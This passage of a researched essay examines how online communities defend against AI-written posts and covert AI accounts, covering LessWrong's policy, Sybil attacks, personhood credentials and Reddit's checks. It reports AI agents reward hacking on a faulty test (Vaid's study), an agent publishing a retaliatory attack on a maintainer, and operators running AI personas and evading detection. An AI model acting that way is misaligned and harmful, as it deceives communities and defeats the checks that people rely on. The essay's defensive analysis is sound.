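By March 2025 that was no longer enough. In the comments under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a moderator reported four or five posts a day written by large language models (LLMs) and called them evidently much worse than the rest. The policy let established members use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not include any AI text. An AI agent could post only together with a person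 who put real thought into the work, unless it had little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

Another commenter asked how the moderators could know that no good AI post had slipped past them. Nobody could really answer, because if moderators catch only the bad AI posts, AI text will look bad to them however good the rest may be. One moderator wrote that telling AI submissions from human ones had become much harder in the previous month or two, and that this mattered because moderators gave a new user only a few minutes of attention and style was the quickest clue.

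People asked for exceptions for reasons such as ADHD or not speaking English as a first language. A moderator replied that the site made none, because a good reason for using AI did not improve the text and the staff did not have time to check who had one. A commenter who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, an English test, called the policy a filter against ideas from other cultures. Another non-native speaker disagreed and suggested risking the grammar mistakes. The moderator was sorry about the loss but thought that, at worst, non-native speakers were back where they had been before AI. Unlike Gilbert's historians, these writers did use AI, so the rule itself excludes them, rather than a moderator's mistake in detecting AI.

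### The 2026 revision and the argument from testimony

In early 2026 the LessWrong staff admitted that their style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The new rules, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, require writers to put AI text in a marked block whose heading names the model. This applies to text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and to a person's text that a model substantially revised. It does not apply to light editing, computer code, or facts and arguments that somebody found with a model's help and then put in their own words. A newcomer's first post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of such blocks.

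The staff also began automatically screening posts by established members, as they already did for new users. Software scores each post for AI text outside the blocks and rejects those above a threshold, which the staff lowered at the same time.

They justified this by saying that people who read an argument want to know what its author believes and how firmly. An author who is asked why they are so sure of a claim gives a bad answer if they say that a model wrote the sentence and that, on reflection, they are not so sure. The idea came from an essay arguing that AI text is not testimony. One moderator instead emphasized the implied promise that each statement is worth the reader's time. A commenter added that writing something yourself proves that you have worked on it.

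This norm is human-only, or close to it, but the staff mostly have to enforce it by looking at the text. One established writer described dictating a draft, having a model rewrite it in the writer's own voice and then editing the result, and worried that several popular posts would now need labels. Moderators replied that the posts were fine, since they had scored zero on the detector and did not look like AI to the moderators either. Text from a model can therefore pass if it reads enough like human writing, even though the rule is about where the words came from.

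The moderators also argued that most contributors deal with one another repeatedly. In 2025 one of them wrote that lying about AI use would not work "for that many iterations". Repeated contact probably exposes a person who cannot defend their own post, but it works less well against an operator whose model can also answer the follow-up questions.

### What survives better text

In *a letter to the editor*, a new LessWrong member was surprised by how many rejections cited suspected AI text. One commenter replied that nobody minded skilful use of AI and that the moderators only wanted to weed out careless posts. Another had understood the new policy to mean that this tolerance was about to end. The two commenters disagreed about whether LessWrong judges a post's quality or whether a human wrote it, and improvements in AI models affect these two judgements very differently.

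AskHistorians' older rule requires answers to be thorough and correct. A historian can check an answer against the evidence without knowing who wrote it. As models improve, more of their answers will pass, but this doesn't harm a community that cares only about good answers.

Reviewers get worse at telling people from AI as models improve, because they rely on mistakes and mannerisms that better models avoid. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants were AI. If reviewers catch only half of the AI accounts, 250 get in alongside 475 people. If they suspect AI applicants no more often than human ones, 475 of each get in. They are then rejecting one applicant in twenty more or less at random, and turning away 25 people does nothing to lower the share of AI accounts among those admitted.

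Judging quality takes time, though, as Wikipedia's reviewers found. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each submission, five AI posts a day take 25 minutes, but 500 a day would take almost 42 hours. Once bad posts read as smoothly as good ones, moderators can no longer reject most of them after reading a few lines. A LessWrong moderator guessed in 2025 that AI posts would be worth having only if they were at least as good as the better half of members' posts, and perhaps the top quarter. The worst of what members wrote was already below the standard the staff wanted, and stayed up only because checking it all would have taken too much work.

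Woof.group can't judge posts by how well they are argued or sourced. Members care about a post on somebody's new bicycle because they half know the person. Kingsbury writes of not knowing how to tell such a post from an advertisement. Applications pose the same problem, because each describes a life that no moderator can look up.

Kingsbury considers having moderators interview applicants, but that takes time, and colleagues had told Kingsbury of people who faked job interviews with AI prompts and live video manipulation. Kingsbury also considers hiding instructions on the sign-up page, which might fool an AI model until operators adapted. In a comment on the post, Tim Bray reported that the server CoSocial.ca charges $50 a year, and doubted that any existing spam business could survive that. Lloyd and colleagues expect communities to ask for signs of effort, and point to older customs such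 as a photograph of oneself holding a dated sheet of paper, though image models can now make those.

Members could also admit only people a moderator has met in person. Kingsbury thinks this might work, but it would shut out some of the people who need the server most, such as those who are closeted, live under a hostile government or have nobody like them nearby. Kingsbury guessed that such forums had five or ten years left and was putting more effort into bars, clubs and parties.

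## Proof of personhood: one account for each human being

Woof.group's moderators mostly had to judge applicants by what they wrote. Proof of personhood instead checks that each account belongs to a different human being, without necessarily revealing who. Checking that the people are different matters as much as checking that they are human, because one operator with a thousand accounts can outvote a community of several hundred people. On 2 November 2026 a dealer was selling new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents each, according to Novaknown, so a thousand would have cost $93.

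### The Sybil attack

Security researchers call one person posing as many a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur of Microsoft Research, argued that a large network of strangers cannot prevent such attacks without a trusted authority. Douceur was writing about computers that store one another's files. Keeping copies on three machines is no safer than keeping one if the same person secretly runs all three. In his model, participants know one another only through messages, as members of most online communities do.

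Without an authority, a participant can either test a newcomer directly or rely on others it has already accepted. The only useful test is a task that one participant could not do twice over. Douceur's main example is a puzzle. The tester picks a large random number *y*, and the newcomer has to find *x* and *z* such that

$$\mathrm{LSB}_n\big(\mathrm{hash}(x \mid y \mid z)\big) = 0$$

which means that the last *n* binary digits of the result are all zero. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the newcomer can only guess, and each extra digit doubles the expected work. The tester can check an answer in one step.

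Suppose a forum sets a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop ten minutes. Douceur proved four limits on a defence of this kind:

- An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 people.
- Unless the forum tests everybody at the same moment, the number is unlimited. One laptop solving puzzles one after another would collect 144 accounts a day.
- If any three members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with three accounts can vouch for as many more as they like.
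- If members do their own testing at different times, even one laptop can show a different face to each group of vouchers. In a forum of 500 that requires five vouchers, it could establish 100 identities.

A forum can't realistically require its members to own identical computers and prove themselves at the same time, so Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority. Lobsters and Advogato could limit the damage from bad vouching partly because they had some authority. Lobsters moderators could cut off a branch of the invitation tree, and an Advogato administrator chose whom to trust first.

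According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification works only if the certifying authority gives each participant exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no way to ensure this. He remarked, however, that solutions for people generally depend on some contact in the physical world.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed such an authority, or rather several. The paper has 32 authors, some of them from OpenAI and Microsoft. They rely on two things AI cannot do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break well-made cryptography. Their scheme has five steps:

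1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already had a credential from it. A state could offer one to everybody with a tax number, for example.
2. The person keeps the credential on a phone or other device, and the issuer stores as little about them as it can.
3. When a site asks for evidence, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a valid credential without showing which one.
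4. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym. The person always has the same pseudonym at that site and a different one everywhere else, so the site can refuse a second account.
5. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm it from time to time, so that a stolen or sold one stops working.

One common way to make the pseudonym starts with a secret random number *s* on the phone, which the issuer certifies without seeing it:

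$$\text{pseudonym} = \mathrm{hash}(s,\ \text{site address})$$

A phone always produces the same string for a given site, which exposes a second sign-up. Different sites get unrelated strings, and they could not match them even by comparing records with each other and the issuer, because none of them knows *s*. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the string came from a certified *s*, so nobody can make one up. Friedman and Resnick's carbon-paper envelope of 2001 did much the same job.

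Under this scheme, one person could still have a few accounts. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person, because a single worldwide issuer would have too much power and too much data. A forum that accepted three issuers would let each person have up to three accounts. An operator who wanted a thousand accounts would need at least 334 people, which is still much harder than spending $93.

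Enrolment is the weak point. Adler and colleagues warn that if people can enrol by uploading a selfie and a photograph of a driving licence, an operator can fake both with AI. Unless enrolment requires a visit in person, or a document that somebody once had to collect in person, the cryptography would protect credentials belonging to people who don't exist.

### Reddit's human checks

After the r/changemyview experiment, Huffman announced that Reddit would need to know whether its users were human, but added, "we never want to know your name or who you are" (quoted by Social Media Today). Reddit began the checks on 25 March 2026. By then, automated spam had brought down a relaunch of Digg, an older link-sharing site, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

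Reddit checks only accounts that look automated, based on signals such as how fast they post. Huffman said the checks would be rare. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget reported that at launch Reddit accepted passkeys and Face ID and was still considering World ID, which is based on iris scans. Novaknown listed World ID among the accepted methods in November. Reddit uses government documents only where the law requires them, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

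These methods prove quite different things:

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey (a key stored on a device or in a password manager) or Face ID | Somebody was probably there to unlock it | Whether the same person has unlocked a hundred other accounts |
| World ID | A person who has enrolled only once | Who writes the posts |
| Government document | The holder's age or identity | Who writes the posts |

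PPC Land (2026) notes the gap in the first row of the table. If each prompt takes a minute, an operator with 100 flagged accounts could clear them all in under two hours. Reddit's initial checks therefore slow automation but do not address the Sybil problem.

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but this is a long-standing operation and not a result of the checks, according to a correction in PPC Land. Reddit does not seem to have published how many accounts it has checked, or how many failed. Replacing every removed account at 9.3 cents each would cost operators a total of $9,300 a day. Reddit also reported that users saw 20% less spam in March 2026 than in January, according to CX Today (2026), but the checks started only in the last week of March.

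Alongside the checks, Reddit began putting an "App" label on the profiles of permitted bots on 31 March, and it asked developers to register their bots (Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026)). Like Wikipedia's approval rule, this mainly covers bots whose operators are open about them.

Reddit lets people post AI-written text, though individual subreddits may forbid it. Huffman called such writing annoying but part of how people will communicate. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would therefore have passed verification, since a researcher was behind each one. That is true of passkeys, but a check for distinct people would have limited a team of three to three accounts instead of 13. Those three accounts could still have posted the experiment's 14 comments a day, averaging fewer than five each, so a subreddit would also have needed a limit on comments.

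Many Reddit users disliked the announcement, and some said they would leave if Reddit ever required identity documents. They also worried that Reddit would mistake people for bots. PPC Land cites a woman who lost her Instagram account that way and could not get it back by sending in videos of herself. Reddit also counts comments that accuse an account of being a bot as a signal. On AskHistorians, such accusations often fell on real experts and people writing in a second language, so Reddit may check the wrong people. Anyone with a grudge could also use an accusation to trigger a check.

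In October 2026 Reddit said it planned to make people log in even to read the site, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Someone who wrongly failed a personhood check might then lose access to the archive too.

### World ID and smaller schemes

World ID is the publicly available system closest to Adler's scheme. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, developed it under the name Worldcoin. A ball-shaped device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and issues a credential if it finds no match. The person does not have to give a name or show a document.

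Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. The other systems Adler and colleagues list were much smaller. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. Even if Worldcoin's sign-ups have tripled since 2024 and everyone enrolled uses Reddit every day, more than four fifths of Reddit's daily users would have no World ID.

Checking that each person is new gets harder as the system grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every trillion comparisons. By the time *N* people have tried to enrol, it has made about *N*²/2 comparisons, so the expected number of people it has wrongly turned away is

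$$\frac{N^2}{2} \times 10^{-12}$$

Suppose a scheme compares every person with every other and wrongly matches one pair in a trillion. It would produce 18 false matches among 6 million people and 32 million among 8 billion, and each would lead to someone being wrongly told that they already had a credential. The error rate is hypothetical, but in any such scheme the number of comparisons grows with the square of the population, so an issuer that covers one province has a much easier job.

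Some governments have restricted World's data collection, saying it broke local law, and have since lifted some of these restrictions. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a digital credential that resembles Adler's design.

Other sites use looser checks. X, formerly Twitter, requires people who write its Community Notes, which add context to posts, to have a phone number that no other contributor has used. In October 2026 a number that would pass X's sign-up check cost 31 cents. Discord, a chat service, asks some British users for a face scan or an identity document, but this is to check their age, and Reddit's age checks in Britain work the same way. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys, a company called Persona examines the photograph or document and keeps it for at most seven days, and Reddit stores only the result and a date of birth. Users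 have to trust Persona to delete the pictures, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof the site never receives anything it would need to delete.

### Handing the account to an AI

Neither a CAPTCHA at registration nor a credential can stop a person from handing the account to an AI afterwards. Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that credentials greatly reduce the scale of the problem. One person with one verified account can still spread falsehoods or run a romance scam, but cannot add a crowd of invented supporters. A site that forbids handing over accounts would have to look for signs of it, such as activity at all hours, which an operator can avoid by programming the AI to be inactive for part of each day.

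They also see a use for openly sharing credentials with software. A member could register an AI assistant under their own credential, and the site could suspend the member's right to use assistants if the assistant misbehaved. That would suit a community that cares only about conduct. It would help a community with a human-only norm much less, since a hundred members who each let an AI write for them would all hold valid credentials.

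People can also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" wherever one credential can open any number of accounts, with hired people verifying all day for bots. A limit of one account per site makes this much more expensive, because each hired person is used up after one account. If a person charged $20 to verify an account, the costs would compare like this:

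| Accounts wanted | Bought at 9.3 cents | Verified by people paid $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $1.21 | $260 |
| 1,000 | $93 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $930 | $200,000 |

The top row matches the size of the Zurich experiment, and a company with a product to sell could easily afford $260. In the bottom row, money may not be the main obstacle, because the operator has to find 10,000 people, keep them willing to confirm their credentials whenever these expire, and hope that none of them tells a journalist. The $20 price is a guess, and it could be far lower in places where wages are low and few people use the site.

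Expiry also burdens honest members. If credentials last a year, a buyer can use each one for up to a year. Monthly confirmation would cut that to a month, but every member would have to confirm twelve times a year, and some would stop bothering.

### A ban that follows the person

The supporters' best argument, at least for communities that already have moderators, is that personhood credentials make bans harder to evade. On LambdaMOO, the player lucifuge2 had already been punished several times under other names. On MetaFilter, a banned member can return for $5. With a personhood credential, the site blocks the person's pseudonym, and their phone can only ever produce the same one again.

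Even mediocre detection is useful when banned accounts can't be replaced, because the bans add up. Suppose an operator has recruited 100 people, and moderators find and ban one in ten of the operator's remaining accounts each month. If the accounts can be replaced, the operator buys about ten new ones a month and always has 100. If they can't, about 28 remain after a year and 8 after two. But if the AI writes so well that moderators catch only one account in a thousand each month, about 98 will remain after two years.

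Wrongful bans add up in the same way. If moderators mistakenly ban one honest member in a thousand each month, about 11% of those who would have stayed for ten years will have been banned by the end. Today most of them could open another account, which weakens enforcement but helps people who did nothing wrong. Adler and colleagues recognise that people can break a rule by accident, and ask sites to make their rules easy to find beforehand. A right of appeal would help more. Time-limited bans would also reduce the harm, though they would let the operator's people back in just as soon.

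The scheme's privacy limits what a ban can do, because no site can recognise another site's pseudonyms. A hoaxer could still move from one support group to the next. People who rent out their credentials also risk little, since someone who has never wanted to post on r/changemyview loses nothing by being banned there. Linking bans across sites would deter such people, but it would also reduce privacy, a drawback Friedman and Resnick saw in using one name across several forums.

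### Who gets left out and who decides

According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and some 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity they can use online. Refugees, older people who find the technology confusing, and anybody without a suitable phone may have trouble getting or keeping a credential. Adler and colleagues answer that people could choose among issuers with different requirements, and that sites could require credentials only for extra features. They add that a credential could be easier to get than the documents some services demand now. All of that depends on how issuers and sites behave, and a community overrun by AI accounts would be tempted to require the credential for everything.

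Some people who qualify for a personhood credential would still stay away. Members of Woof.group who have not come out might not believe that a government credential hides their membership from the government, even if the mathematics is sound. South Korea gives some idea of the risk. It required users of large websites to verify their real names until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, and the evidence that participation fell is clearer than the evidence that discussion improved. Personhood credentials do not reveal names, so they should frighten fewer people, but nobody seems to have measured this in a working community.

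An issuer also decides who counts as a person. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, whose posts might then look like the work of bots. A dishonest issuer could mount its own Sybil attack by inventing people. Outsiders might notice if a country of five million issued seven million credentials, but they would probably not notice five thousand extra. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published software and competing issuers. Competition protects people whom one issuer refuses, but it does less against invented people, because a forum that accepts five issuers is exposed to fraud at any of them.

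Financial interests also complicate the choice of issuer. World is tied to a cryptocurrency, and Adler and colleagues mention such tokens as a possible source of mixed motives. Their own position is a little awkward because several of them worked for OpenAI, whose co-founder Altman also co-founded World's developer. They thank an employee of that developer for his help and state that the paper endorses no particular system.

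## Which defences would hold against undetectable AI participants

AI text reaches communities by several routes, and a defence that blocks one may do nothing about another. For example, a personhood credential limits how many accounts one operator can run, but it doesn't stop a member with a valid credential from posting text from a chatbot.

### Three sources of AI accounts

A ghostwritten member is a real person with one account who posts AI text under their own name. Examples include the LessWrong writer who had a model redraft dictated notes and a beginner who pastes a chatbot's article into Wikipedia because it seems helpful. These people usually want to belong, so a moderator can reason with them.

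A bulk operator runs thousands of disposable accounts and doesn't mind losing most of them. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) showed how little skill this takes. In a four-week contest, student teams used bots to try to sway an invented election on a simulated social network whose 4,000 citizens were also AI. The 108 teams, with up to 40 bots each, wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. If every team used all its bots, each bot averaged about 58 posts a day. Three quarters of the students surveyed had never used a social network's official programming interface, and half of those who answered afterwards had found it easy to build a bot.

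A patient operator runs fewer accounts, from a handful to perhaps a hundred, that behave well for months. The Zurich researchers did this with 13. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes someone who used the company's AI model to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. The model wrote replies and chose whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts dealt with tens of thousands of real users. None of their posts went viral, but the operator wanted long-term engagement and mostly promoted moderate views. OpenAI has reported on operators who similarly wanted believable everyday personas that would survive enforcement for a long time.

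Researchers usually classify AI accounts by how much the software decides for itself. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates old-style botnets, synthetic personas that people direct, and "malicious AI swarms", which adapt to what happens and pursue a goal with some autonomy. For a community's defences, the number of accounts and the care taken over each one matter more. A swarm would combine large numbers with careful behaviour by each account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, think one operator could run thousands of such personas, each with its own memory and tone. They are projecting from existing techniques and do not describe a swarm that anybody has caught.

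### What an AI account costs to run

*Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion, put the cost of a model's side of a debate at about $0.0045. It cited a report that Russian troll farms paid workers $660 a month for 100 comments a day, or about 22 cents a comment. Counting a debate as three comments, the model was 147 times cheaper. At that price, an account that posted three comments a day would cost $1.64 a year, less than MetaFilter's joining fee.

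Accounts are cheap too, though the price depends on the country. Many sites confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone, and dealers sell these confirmations. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia in the year to July 2025. In Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identification rules are stricter, the average was $4.93. A phone check therefore works like a small fee, which buyers can minimise by using numbers from the cheapest country the site accepts.

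The main resource a patient operator uses is attention. In the Zurich experiment, a researcher read every comment before it was posted, while the operator Anthropic banned had handed many of the decisions to the model.

### What each defence makes a newcomer spend

Every defence requires something of newcomers. It filters well if the people a community wants can provide that and unwanted newcomers can't. The table assumes that nobody can recognise an AI account by reading its posts. "Shown" marks entries supported by what happened in a real community. "Inferred" marks entries that follow from how the defence works but that nobody seems to have tested against AI accounts.

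| Defence | What a newcomer spends | Can an AI supply it cheaply? | Which sources it stops | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and shaming | Effort to learn, and pride | Effort yes, and it has no pride to lose | Many ghostwritten members | Shown in part: some Reddit moderators saw less AI text after announcing a rule |
| Waiting period | Time | Yes | None, though it delays bulk operators | Inferred |
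| Fee | Money | For a few accounts, not for thousands | Bulk operators | Inferred |
| Application | Effort | Yes | Only careless bulk operators | Shown: a probably AI-written application got into Woof.group |
| Votes and karma | Effort, and members' approval | Yes, if it writes well | Bulk operators who post junk | Shown: members of r/changemyview upvoted the Zurich accounts |
| Strict moderation | Good work | Increasingly | Anyone whose posts are bad | Shown for weak AI text on Wikipedia and LessWrong |
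| Invitation tree | A member's trust | A little at a time | Bulk operators | Inferred |
| Posting limit | Part of a fixed allowance | Only with more accounts | Bulk operators, if accounts are scarce | Shown in part: arXiv's total rose despite its cap |
| Proof of personhood | A unique body | No, the operator has to recruit people | Bulk operators, and it caps patient ones | Inferred |

Requiring time and effort is no longer a good filter, because people have limited amounts of both and AI accounts have plenty. Suppose 900 people and 100 AI accounts want to join a forum, and a two-week wait makes half of the people lose interest but none of the AI accounts drop out. The AI share of newcomers then rises from 10% to 18%. An application form has the same effect if it puts off people but not AI accounts. A wait may still be worth having for what people learn during it, which was Haughey's original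 reason, but it no longer keeps automated accounts out.

Correction works on people who care what a community thinks of them, and an AI agent may not react as a person would. In February 2026 an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library whose volunteers require a human to be involved in each contribution. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the code, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. At that point nobody had admitted to running it, so it was unclear whether a person had told it to retaliate. Large projects have people to deal with such cases, but a maintainer of a smaller one told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026)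 that its volunteers were praying not to be the next target.

Money, trust and physical presence are harder to supply in bulk, but a community that demands them also needs a posting limit, since otherwise an operator could post as much as they like from a single account. Suppose the invented forum's 500 regulars each write two posts a day and the forum allows nobody more than two. An operator would need about five accounts to write one post in a hundred, and 500 to write half of all posts.

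| What the forum requires | 5 accounts | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Only an account, at 9.3 cents | $0.47 | $46.50 |
| A $5 fee | $25 | $2,500 |
| A credential from a different person for each account, at a guessed $20 | $100 | $10,000 |
| An invitation from a different member for each account | 5 members deceived | 500 members deceived, which is all of them |

The invitation requirement makes it practically impossible for anyone to write half the posts with AI, and the $20 credential makes it expensive. None of these requirements would stop a company with an advertising budget from writing one post in a hundred. They also don't affect a member whose posts are ghostwritten by AI, since that person needs only the one account they are entitled to.

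Votes are a weak protection once an operator has many accounts, because the accounts can vote as well as post. In the example, 500 of them could cancel out every regular's vote. Slashdot's rationing of moderation points would only slow this down.

Strict moderation is the only defence in the table that applies to all three sources, because it removes bad posts whoever sent them. It would still let good AI posts through, and it takes up reviewers' time. The students' bots wrote about 252,000 posts a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 2,100 hours, or about 260 moderators working eight-hour days. If each of the 4,320 bots could post only once a day, reading their posts would take 36 hours, which four or five people could manage. A posting limit would therefore make strict moderation practical, provided that extra accounts are hard to get.

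### Looking for coordination instead of AI

Even if moderators can't recognise an AI post, accounts that act together may still be detectable. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor live traffic for patterns that would be unlikely if the accounts were independent, and to open the results to public audit. This doesn't require judging whether a post is true or who wrote it. They expect it to make large campaigns more expensive and riskier, but not to catch everything. An operator can vary the accounts' posting times and styles, and genuine crowds also arrive in bursts, as MetaFilter's did after the 11 September attacks. The monitoring would also miss a patient operator who uses only one account.

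Volunteer moderators are badly placed to find AI accounts because they see little besides posts and usernames. Platforms see more, and Reddit caught most of the Zurich accounts. AI companies can analyse how customers use their models, which is how Anthropic found the persona network.

An operator can avoid that kind of scrutiny by running a model at home. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) used ordinary hardware to have four small models play eight political personas in 180 discussions taken from r/changemyview. Persona design affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, they held to their assigned ideology more strongly and wrote more extreme replies. One of the four models also graded all the replies, including its own, so the results don't show whether people would have found the personas convincing.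 Olejnik suggests that such accounts might give themselves away by being too consistent. Moderators would first need to know how consistent real members are, and some regulars are also easy to predict.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose symbolic subscription fees and periodic identity checks that still let people post anonymously. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. A community that runs its own server doesn't have this motive to tolerate fake accounts, but it also has much less data.

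### Whether AI participants learn norms

If a community cares only about conduct, whether a newcomer can learn how to behave matters more than whether it is an AI. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI newcomer could learn a norm in a simulated world of cafés, shops and post offices. The AI ran errands, such as ordering at a counter and then leaving, among characters who obeyed a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm about, for instance, which door to use or what shape a queue should take. Whenever anyone broke the norm, a red X appeared on them for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the AI had to run new errands without breaking the norm.

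The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished both its errands without a violation 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of the models' difficulty lay in working out the norm. The best human attempts reached 88%, which overstates typical human performance because it takes the best result on each norm.

The models learned most from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from certain characters. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, and dropped the belief only when it was penalised itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and learning from their own mistakes. The newcomers to political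 subreddits whom Rajadesingan studied had likewise adjusted before their first comment. An AI newcomer to a forum might need more correction than a person where norms are unwritten, and less where they are written down.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a forum. A group of AI agents discussed exam questions and shared their reasoning only with newcomers who followed a hidden rule of style, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Anyone else got the reply "No response", which resembles a moderator silently removing a post. A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a strong model wrote its messages. It did better when the researchers added a separate step for working out the rule.

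The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, like a favourite symbol or word. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and several copied them more often than the norm. When the researchers capped replies at 200 words and made the habits long-winded, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomers kept copying and got worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who imitate pointless actions less when doing so has a downside. On a real forum, an AI newcomer might pick up the mannerisms of one talkative regular and pass them on to the next arrivals.

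Both experiments used norms that the models couldn't have encountered before. Most communities' norms are less arbitrary, and many have years of public discussion that a model can read first. Members of r/changemyview readily accepted the Zurich accounts.

AI agents may also enforce norms on one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *MoltNet* (2026) found that most topic communities had developed recognisable types of post and that agents objected when something didn't fit. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts containing risky instructions were more likely to draw replies that enforced a norm. Neither result shows that the rebuked agents changed their behaviour.

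Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents keep a rule they already know after seeing others break it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents who couldn't finish to stop and explain why. Cheating included writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, where software marked any code that had passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

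The agents had a written rule about what they should do, but they followed what other agents did. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw the rejected cheats in the record cheated too. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would have stopped it from spreading. If the result carries over to forums, a community with many AI members should remove bad posts instead of leaving them up with a label. LessWrong's public list of rejected posts might then lead AI newcomers to imitate those posts.

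Early warnings worked much better. In one experiment, the record contained one unlabelled cheat, and 61 of 80 agents copied it. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 copied it, and after two warnings only 2 did. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, the share who cheated rose from 11% on the first problem to 30% after three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%.

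These results have several limitations. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat could see how to pass a test that correct code would fail, so they may have been learning a method as much as a norm, whereas posting off topic requires no such method. All the tasks were programming problems, and no people took part, so the experiments can't show whether people would have resisted better. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect was weaker in some other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases.

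People in a forum vary, so a bad example tempts only some of them. If 100 AI members ran on the same model, they might all keep a norm or nearly all drop it in the same week, and moderators who can't identify the accounts wouldn't know which to expect.

### Whether well-behaved AI members do harm

A community that cares only about conduct seems to have little to fear from an AI member who keeps every norm. A correct, civil answer helps the person who asked, whether or not a human wrote it. Searching for such accounts can do harm, as when AskHistorians moderators banned real people by mistake. AI members could also help with the teaching. The invented forum needs 2,000 more corrections a month than it gets, and a program that knew the rules could make them all. Schroeder and colleagues, who write mostly about dangers, accept that personal AI tools could help people who lack the time or language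 skills to take part, provided that they disclose the tools and impersonate nobody.

Nearly all of these benefits would remain if AI members disclosed that they were AIs. An account that openly belongs to an AI can answer questions and correct beginners just as well, although some readers would ignore it. So the argument is a reason to let AI members in, but a much weaker reason to let them pass as people.

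The strongest objection to hidden AI members is that people treat other members' posts as evidence of what people think. Suppose 20 accounts discuss a water filter and 14 recommend it. If one operator runs eight of the 14, the other 12 members are evenly split, and a reader who counts opinions will wrongly conclude that most members recommend the filter. All eight posts could be polite, on topic and accurate about the filter, so a moderator reading them one at a time would find nothing to remove. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a crowd's combined judgement is good only when its members judge independently.

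How much this changes minds is uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that people ran that campaign by hand and that it also aimed to spread distrust. A small forum is more exposed than Twitter in one respect, since most of its active members may read the same thread.

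A single AI account can't fake a majority, but it can invent experiences, as the Zurich account did when it claimed to have worked at a domestic violence shelter. It can also change without warning. People who have been helpful for two years usually keep behaving the same way, which is why regulars trust them. An operator can rewrite an AI account's instructions in an afternoon, and could do so for a hundred trusted accounts at once.

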